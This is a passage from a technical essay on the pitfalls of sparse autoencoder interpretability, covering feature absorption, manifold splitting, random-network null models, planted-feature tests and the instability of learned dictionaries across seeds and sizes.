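Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption. They considered a range of dictionaries running from the intended one to the absorbing one, and proved that the penalty falls steadily along the way. (Their penalty leaves out the lengths of the vectors, so the total would fall from 110 to 100.)

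They also found it in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A latent for "short" activated instead. Its vector pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active. Switching off the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's vector, switching it off no longer made much difference.

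Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained by other people. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Because of absorption, a "deception" latent might not activate on cases of insurance fraud if insurance fraud had its own latent.

Real cases are less strict than the snake example, in which every snake word starts with S. In an autoencoder that Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied for the same model, the latent closest to "starts with S" missed 682 such tokens. Of these, 306 activated a latent for the fragment "st", which was also active on "estanding". Overall, the latents that activated in place of a letter's latent were almost never subcategories of that letter, and about half of the tokens that activated them didn't start with it. A toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues also suggests that a loose association is enough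 to cause this effect. They let the narrower feature appear without the broader one 5% of the time. When both were present at strength 1, the broader latent's activity was only 0.67.

### Splitting, opposite pairs and missing families

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asked what must be true of any dictionary that minimises the loss, whatever data it describes. One condition concerns pairs of latents. Let z be the activity of the second latent, m its average activity, and θ the angle between the two latents' vectors. Then:

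−cos θ must lie within the range of (z − m) / m over the inputs where the first latent is inactive

If the two latents are independent and the second has strength 1 on 5% of inputs, then m = 0.05 and the range runs from −1 to 19, which allows every angle. If instead the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is inactive wherever "dog" is, so z is always 0 and the range shrinks to the single value −1. That requires cos θ = 1, so the two vectors point the same way and the latents are the same. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that is active only when another one is.

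A dictionary can satisfy the condition in two ways and still represent labradors. It can have a latent for each breed and none for dogs in general, which researchers call feature splitting. Or it can keep a "dog" latent that does not activate on labradors, which is called absorption. Both replace nested concepts with mutually exclusive categories, so the absence of nested latents in a dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks nested concepts.

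Dorrell checked the condition on an existing autoencoder for GPT-2 small. On text like its training data, none of about 14 million pairs of latents violated it, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. A latent for French loan words, for example, was active across much of French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for a grammatical word was active, though the two had no such relation on the training text. These results apply to an ideal dictionary and ignore the limits of particular encoders. A dictionary can also satisfy the conditions without being the best one.

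Splitting can also go on for a long time. An input that activates two latents at right angles, each at strength 1, adds 2 to the penalty. A new latent pointing in that input's direction would add only 1.41, so with enough spare latents, giving common combinations their own latents lowers the loss. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary, their latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into separate latents for its digits, its letters and encoded text. According to Dorrell, splitting stops only when there is a latent for every distinct direction in which the data lie, measured from the constant vector c. This can happen early, as when an autoencoder with 30 latents used only four on data shaped like a cross.

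The penalty can also push towards merging. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, considered families such as apple, banana and pear under a penalty that charges λ for each active latent. Suppose k members of a family are active, and each has a part of size α that the others don't share. Using one "fruit" latent instead of k separate ones saves (k − 1)λ and adds kα² to the error, so the single latent is cheaper when:

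λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the switch comes at λ = 0.375. In 30 tests on synthetic data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted value. A researcher who raises λ from 0.3 to 0.4 could therefore report "fruit" instead of three separate fruits, even though the network hasn't changed.

Dorrell also explains the pairs of latents that point in opposite directions and are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Sun and colleagues had found such pairs in Gemma 2, and the pairs disappeared when the autoencoder could use negative activity. Dorrell worked out the case of a single quantity that varies along a line. If the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, the best dictionary uses one latent. Otherwise, the best dictionary uses two, which point in opposite directions from the median. A network that tracks formality on a single scale might therefore appear to have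 separate features for formality and informality.

### Days of the week

Some concepts don't seem to be directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle in sums such as "two days after Monday".

An autoencoder has to describe a circle with straight vectors and no negative activity. With four vectors at right angles, a point that lies on one of them costs 1 in penalty, while a point halfway between two costs 1.41. With n evenly spaced vectors, the halfway points cost 1 / cos(180°/n), which is 1.08 for eight vectors and 1.01 for 24. So each increase lowers the penalty a little, although the circle has no natural divisions. When Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*,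 trained autoencoders on a plain circle, the latents did cut it into arcs, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of them. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.)

Latents that an autoencoder uses to divide a circle can't represent other features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because it used most of its latents on a single common manifold. But when the researchers let the distance from the centre vary, the autoencoders stopped dividing the shape. The researchers couldn't say which case real networks resemble.

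In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested how five types of autoencoder represent the shapes formed by concepts such as days, years and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of latents describes the whole shape. At the other extreme, the shape shatters, and each stretch of it has a separate latent. They mostly found something in between, which they call dilution, where many overlapping latents each cover part of the shape. A good reconstruction then needed far more latents than the shape has dimensions. Among the latents for years, some were active once every ten years and tracked the last digit, while others tracked the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these latents might label it "years ending in 7" and not notice that it is part of a timeline.

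Bhalla and colleagues also partly defend sparse autoencoders. They argue that if the reconstruction is good, the shape must still be there, spread over many latents. They recovered several shapes by grouping latents that tend to be active together or exclude each other, and found one that nobody had been looking for, which represents measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. They call this grouping a workaround because latents that respond to several things make it less reliable.

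*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that, for weekdays, the pieces are real and the circle is largely an artifact. Researchers had averaged the activations for each of the seven days and drawn a smooth curve through the averages, so the points between the days came from the curve-fitting. Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation in Llama 3.1 8B around this curve in equal steps. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The program in the temperament example had no such jumps. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it had moved the activation in a late layer, where few layers remained to turn a gradual change into a step.

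They also looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days on the circle. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a different direction, taken from prompts about early and late times, changed it by more than an hour. Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. In ordinary web text, the context shifted all seven days together and left the gaps between them mostly empty.

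So for weekdays, one latent per day may be a better description than a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are unusually discrete, and that a weak response to small changes may not mark a real state of the network. They haven't tested continuous concepts such as colour.

### Defending the assumptions

Every instrument rests on assumptions, and people can correct for distortions they understand. Dorrell could derive the oddities of sparse dictionaries because the assumptions are explicit in the loss. Absorption also leaves a trace in the broader latent's encoder, which contains a negative copy of the narrower feature. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this trace to find absorption and perhaps to recover the hierarchy behind it. Other researchers change the autoencoder's design, as in *Tree SAE* (2026), which learns features in a hierarchy.

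In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single directions with small blocks of directions. Their penalty limits how many blocks are active but not how activity is spread within a block, so one block can represent a whole circle. On synthetic mixtures of lines and curved shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder.

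The new design also has faults. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested it on their own synthetic shapes. Blocks recovered 77% of the shapes well, compared with 36% for a standard autoencoder, but some shapes still split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. A modified selection rule raised the 77% to 90%. Because every block had three dimensions, one block sometimes combined as many as three unrelated straight-line features.

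A more ambitious defence is that the world, or the network, is itself organised sparsely. The best evidence comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse coding algorithm on photographs of nature, with no information about the brain. It learned small, tilted edge detectors that resembled the responses physiologists had recorded from cells in the visual cortex. Each of these detectors was a single direction, but Fel and colleagues note that a later method, which learned groups of directions from natural images, reproduced a different kind of cell in the same area, which responds to an edge regardless of its exact position.

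### Telling a good assumption from a projection

Olshausen and Field's result was convincing because other people had already recorded from the cells. There is no such record for a language model, so the evidence has to be less direct.

One test compares how briefly different methods can describe the same activations. The length of a description includes what is needed to state which units are active, how active they are, and what error remains. Reconstruction error alone would always favour bigger blocks, but this measure also counts the extra numbers they require. Fel and colleagues found that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions in an image network, and that most concepts took up two to four dimensions. They also found that the curve detectors in an early image network, which had looked like separate neurons for separate orientations, all read from one continuous family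 of curves. A continuous description seems more natural here than for the days of the week, since images contain curves at every angle. But a short description still describes only the activations, and some of their structure comes from the input.

If ReLU and JumpReLU encoders both find a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is real, because both encoders draw flat boundaries. The evidence would be stronger if the concept also turned up with SpaDE or with blocks.

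It also matters whether the method could have given a different answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues analysed clusters of points whose labels had no hierarchy, but a hierarchy appeared in the results. The latents that were all active on an inner cluster also covered 92% to 95% of its outer neighbours, compared with 70% to 73% in the other direction. Someone who found this pattern in a language model might mistake the inner concept for a general category and the outer ones for its subcategories, when the pattern came from where the boundaries fell.

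Labels need testing on inputs that nobody chose with the label in mind. Zhang, Lin and colleagues searched each of 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B for the latent that best covered the words starting with each letter. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. One latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it meant something closer to "b near the start". A rule written to describe this latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

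## Would the same features turn up in an untrained network?

Pierre Louis had no unbled patients to compare with his bled ones. A researcher who reports a high interpretability score only for a trained network lacks the same kind of comparison. A copy of the network with random weights, which statisticians call a null model, would provide one. The copy has learned nothing, so any features a method reports in it must come from the text, the architecture or the method.

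### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal significantly tracked the task. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tests each one, so some pass by chance. With 10,000 cubes and a threshold that chance passes once in 1,000 tests, about ten cubes will pass even in a dead brain. A correction for multiple comparisons makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows, and it removes the salmon's responses.

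*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar exercise, in which researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they found the directions along which these averages varied most and checked whether a sentence's position along each one correlated with the reviewer's verdict. Some correlations passed the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05. The researchers also trained a simple probe on each layer, and it predicted the verdict on held-out sentences better than chance.

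As with the salmon, running many tests can produce false positives. With 12 layers and 50 directions in each, for example, there would be 600 tests, and about 30 would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.00008. The researchers do not expect their weak correlations to survive this correction.

No such correction removes the probe's result, because the result isn't a fluke. A random network still gives each word its own vector. If the layers simply carried those vectors forward, the average activation for a sentence of n words would be:

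a = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here r₁ is the random vector for the first word, and so on. The projection of a onto any direction is a weighted word count. Random vectors in BERT's 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the projection onto r(wonderful) − r(awful) is higher when a sentence contains "wonderful", lower when it contains "awful", and almost unaffected by other words. A probe can find this direction, and testing it on more reviews would only make the result more statistically significant. The activations contain the information only because the reviewer's words did.

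Comparing the trained network with random copies of it does catch this problem. The researchers train the same probe on B random copies and compute:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers compared a trained BERT with 100 random copies on 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. With only 1,000 sentences, the researchers could have missed a modest advantage, and the later layers did trend towards one.

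On other tasks, training made a detectable difference. For parts of speech, the trained model's middle layers did better than the random copies. For the coordinates of places, the researchers used the small model Pythia 160M, kept its trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model explained clearly more than that by its final layers.

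### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap's group ran this comparison for sparse autoencoders. In Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the subjects were the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained autoencoders on up to five versions of each model:

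| Version | Layers | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including word vectors | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, excluding word vectors | Random in the same way | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

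Each autoencoder used 32 latents per token and had 64 latents for every dimension of the activations. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, the language model Llama 3.1 70B generated a label from the examples that activated the latent most strongly. It then used the label to classify whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1.

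In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. Reconstruction measures followed much the same pattern. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. One reason may be that the larger models had larger dictionaries. The largest model's dictionary has 262,144 latents, about five for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, so every token could have its own latent. The smallest model's dictionary has only 32,768, fewer than one per token.

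The scores fall to chance in the noise control, which keeps everything the layers learned but breaks the link between a token and its vector. They stay high in the random versions, which discard the training but keep that link. A high score therefore required tokens to have consistent vectors, and in the larger models this was nearly enough to produce one.

Some latents in untrained networks were active on the same word, or part of a word, across different meanings. In one random network, a latent at layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Tony Stark", "Starkville" and "Stark Raving Solutions". Llama labelled the latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In a network at step 0, a latent was active on "trainers", whether the word meant staff at a tennis club, devices for practising medical procedures or a pair of shoes.

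To measure how closely a latent is tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the latent's activity on its strongest examples that falls on the token w. A latent active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 2.1. In trained networks the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it was generally lower, and latents in later layers were no more complex than those in earlier ones.

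In random networks, the higher a latent's entropy, meaning the more varied the tokens it responded to, the lower its label tended to score. But trained networks also contained latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. This difference, which isn't visible in the average score, is the best evidence in the study that the autoencoders picked up something learned.

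The score was also a poor measure of the autoencoder's quality. On Pythia 1B, the researchers trained very small autoencoders with two latents per dimension and only four active per token. These reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard ones, but their labels scored about as well.

The re-randomised networks keep the scale of the trained weights, so they are not completely untrained. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is why these networks resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 version did. They leave open whether autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones, and conclude only that the average score doesn't show it.

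### How random layers pass on the structure of text

It may seem odd that a random network has any structure for an autoencoder to find. Suppose that the word vectors going into a layer are sums of a few directions, where z₁ is the strength of the first feature and d₁ its direction:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Multiplying x by a table of random weights, W, gives:

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + z₃(Wd₃) + …

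Multiplying by W changes the features' directions without changing their strengths, so if only three features were present before, only three are present after. An autoencoder trained on the output can learn Wd₁ instead of d₁, and the latent will be active on the same inputs and get the same label.

Layers also apply nonlinear functions, which the algebra leaves out. Heap and colleagues squeezed three sparse features into two dimensions, where the data points formed arms, and passed them through a small random network. The arms were still there in the output, with fewer points between them. Random networks may also create some sparsity. When the researchers fed one random noise, an autoencoder could describe the output almost as sparsely as the output from sparse data. They left open whether preserving sparsity or creating it matters more in a full-sized model.

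The design of language models also makes this easier, because each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it received instead of replacing the list. The original word vector is therefore still part of the sum at the last layer, even if every layer in between is random.

The sparse directions that an autoencoder finds in a random network do exist in that network, but a researcher would be wrong to attribute them to training.

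### Planting features and looking for them

Researchers can use a random network to show that a score is too easy to obtain, but not to test whether an autoencoder finds the right features when they exist. For that, they can use artificial data with features they planted themselves. Heap and colleagues planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. At a well-chosen sparsity penalty, autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly.

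Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the task much harder. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder, all with the correct number of latents and the correct average number active. For each planted feature, they found the latent with the closest vector.

When every feature was equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent in BatchTopK, which sets the number of active latents per batch of inputs instead of per input. TopK succeeded on the same data, so the other types can't have failed because the data lacked the necessary information.

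In a second version, the features' frequencies had a long tail, as word frequencies do. The most common appeared in about one input in 16, and the rarest in about one in 316,000. Each of the four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These figures fit together because a few features appear often and many appear rarely. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An autoencoder can miss the rest with almost no increase in reconstruction error. This is worrying for safety research if the relevant concepts are rare in ordinary text.

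Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because their planted features are independent of each other and real ones are not. But their data have unusually many active features for the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 produce a typical reading of √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45, on the direction of an absent feature. The same calculation gives about 0.14 for the data that Heap and colleagues used, and would give about 0.26 for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, with 160 active features. Tests with planted features show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery, but they don't justify using the figure of 7% to 9% as an estimate for language models.

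### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Real models come with no list of features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different null model for them, in which the network is fully trained but part of the autoencoder stays random. They tested three versions. The frozen decoder keeps every latent's vector at its random starting value. The soft-frozen decoder lets each vector move, but its cosine similarity to the starting vector must stay at 0.8 or above. The frozen encoder fixes the random directions that determine when each latent is active, and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.

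Besides reconstruction and interpretability, they used two common tests. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately a classifier can work from that latent alone, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

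These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did less well at probing. The main text gives the soft-frozen decoder 0.88 for interpretability.

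An edit that has no effect should score about 0.5 on causal editing, since it leaves the other facts alone. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The frozen decoder's 0.55 on Gemma is therefore close to what an edit with no effect would score. At the other two layers studied, even fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so matching their scores there is not much of an achievement.

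The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive baseline, but it is also the least random. Any vector v of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as:

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

Here u is a direction at right angles to r that training can freely adjust. The latent has length 1 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If training aligns u with a real feature, the latent has a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. A random vector in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.02 with it, and the closest of all 73,728 random vectors in the dictionary would have a cosine of about 0.1.

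Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within 0.8 of any of the random starts. This rules out a latent that lines up exactly with the feature, but not one that lines up fairly well. Their tests with tighter limits show how much this remaining freedom matters. All the vectors in the table below started in uniformly random directions. The last row differs slightly from the frozen decoder above because that decoder started from random vectors with the same overall spread as real activations, so even it contained some information about the network.

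| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest learned part | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Reconstruction and editing get much worse when the autoencoder's vectors can't change at all during training. Sparse probing doesn't, so its score is almost no evidence that an autoencoder has learned good vectors. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance.

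Interpretability scores and sparse probing depend only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so only freezing the encoder makes the activity random. With the encoder frozen, about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the fully trained version averaged 0.90. That 30% is still notable, and it fits with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that people see patterns in the sentences that score highest along random directions.

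Fully trained autoencoders did better than the frozen ones more often than the abstract suggests. Across three layers in two models, with three runs of each autoencoder, the fully trained ones explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at sparse probing in 21 comparisons and at causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves, and the individual comparisons support that reading.

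### Where training makes a clear difference

Some comparisons do separate trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found clearly higher interpretability scores for a trained one-layer language model than for a random one. This is consistent with the Pythia results, where the gap was widest in the smallest model.

Board games give a much larger gap. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on Othello-GPT and on a similar model that had learned chess from lists of moves. They then compared the latents with facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Coverage takes the best latent for each fact and averages how well these latents identify their facts. Reconstruction measures how much of the board a person could fill in using only latents that are right at least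 95% of the time. Both run from 0 to 1:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Heap and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the nature of language. A word like "serendipitous" is rare, and its appearance in a text is already most of the evidence for the concept. A useful chess concept need not be rare, and no single move in the list expresses it. Whether a knight is on f3 depends on every move that has involved that knight or that square. A random network can pass on the moves, but it can't compute the position from them.

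The measures also differ. A label writer can choose any description that fits a latent's top examples, including one that merely names a token. Karvonen and colleagues fixed their list of facts in advance, so they could find only what they had listed. The trained autoencoders still missed a good deal that linear probes could detect.

Checking whether the same latents reappear when an autoencoder is retrained can also separate trained from random networks, and it requires no list of facts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained several autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only their random starting values, and did the same for a GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents from the trained network reappeared across autoencoders, but few from the random network did. Latents from the random network could still get high interpretability scores.

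### Filtering latents with knockoffs

A null model can also help researchers sort individual latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs. Each latent gets a fake partner that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the property under study. A latent counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more useful than its partner.

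Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through Pythia 70M and took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents at one layer. He made a knockoff for each and trained a classifier to predict positive or negative sentiment from all 1,024. If β is the weight that the classifier gives a latent and β′ the weight it gives the knockoff, the latent's score is:

W = |β| − |β′|

A latent with no connection to sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents with very negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many very positive scores are due to luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method uses the lowest threshold t for which:

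(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This kept 129 of the 512 latents, so at most 11 had equally extreme negative scores. The guarantee assumes that the knockoffs imitate the latents well. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which only roughly fits latents that are often exactly zero.

The filter improves on picking latents that look related to sentiment because it corrects for the number of latents tested, which solves the problem of the salmon. It doesn't solve the problem of the random BERT, because words like "awful" carry information about sentiment in a random network too, so latents for those words could pass the filter there. Running the same filter on a Pythia with random weights would be an easy way to check this.

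The test does not support Enkhbayar's description of the 383 rejected latents as noise or spurious correlations. The filter would be right to reject a latent for French text or dates, since neither has anything to do with whether a review is positive, but that latent could still be a feature of the network. The method is also designed to limit false discoveries and can miss true ones, especially when several latents carry the same information.

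### What a failed comparison means

If latents from random networks reach a score of 0.8 as often as latents from trained ones, a score of 0.8 is no evidence that a latent reflects something learned. This is true however high the score and however many latents the researcher tests. Much of the early evidence for sparse autoencoders has this weakness, because it consisted of readable labels and good scores without a random network for comparison.

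Heap and colleagues found a latent for the word "small" in one of the re-randomised networks. If a trained network also has such a latent, the comparison gives no reason to attribute it to training. The trained network may still use the latent, since it needs information about the current word to predict the next one. Comparing the two networks can't show whether the latent affects the trained network's predictions.

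The choice of null model also determines what a difference means. If a latent appears when the word vectors are trained and the layers are random, but not when both are random, the word vectors are the likely source. If it appears only when the layers are trained too, the layers have probably contributed something. Shuffling the labels, as in the control tasks for probes, tests the probe rather than the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report which of these they used, and notes that several require at most one extra run of the network.

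An average over a hundred latents is too coarse to test an individual label that matters, such as "deception". A random network could have a latent that is active on "lie", "fraud" and "fake", or at least a separate latent for each word. Random layers would be much less likely to produce a latent that is active on a false excuse but inactive when the same excuse is true, if the two texts used the same words in a different order.

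## Do separate analyses find the same features?

Comparing a trained network with a random one can show that a score is too easy to obtain. Researchers can also repeat their analysis of the trained network and check whether they find the same latents. But analyses that share a method can also share its artifacts. Laboratories reproduced the mesosome for more than twenty years, although this apparent structure in bacteria was created by preparing the cells for electron microscopy.

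Suppose an analysis reports a feature 80% of the time if the feature is real and 20% of the time if it is spurious. A positive report is then four times as likely for a real feature as for a spurious one. If a second analysis has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, two positive reports are 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely for a real feature. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 4 because its agreement adds no evidence.

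Two autoencoders of the same type, trained on the same network and text, also share a penalty and flat boundaries, so their agreement rules out little more than luck in their starting values. Disagreement is more informative, because the network can't be the cause of it.

Analyses can also have more in common than researchers realise. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) mention a study that matched latents between autoencoders for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. They later learned from the team at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in that public collection had started from the same random numbers, so the matches probably depended on that shared starting point.

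### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the seed, which sets the random starting values, differed.

Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent with exactly one in the other dictionary and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Chance produces very few such matches, because even the closest of 32,768 random vectors to a given latent in this layer's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

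By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents had good labels. One, whose label scored 0.87, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, was active on short strings of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder might have missed the network's feature for countries in court citations.

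The overlap shrank as the researchers added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and it grew with longer training. It was higher among ReLU autoencoders than among TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries had found more than 90% overlap. Stability alone is not a reason to prefer ReLU autoencoders, though, because a method that always returned a list of the most common words would be perfectly stable without identifying any of the network's features.

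Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of what the model uses. They attribute the disagreement to the loss, which has many local minima (solutions that no small change improves), so different starting values lead to different solutions. There may still be a best dictionary that training rarely reaches.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones contribute little and are mostly rare latents that respond to surface details of the text. Although these latents change from seed to seed, they stay within the same few dimensions. Similarly, Eysenck and Gray chose different personality axes to describe the same plane. In such cases, the plane may be a property of the network even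 if the choice of axes comes from the autoencoder.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small. To test whether a larger dictionary only describes the same things in more detail, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A latent that lowered the error contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised it repeated information the smaller dictionary already had, which was then counted twice.

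Latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, or 43%, were missing from the dictionary half its size. One of them activated on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 on other text to 3.29 on text that activated this latent, while the larger dictionary's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

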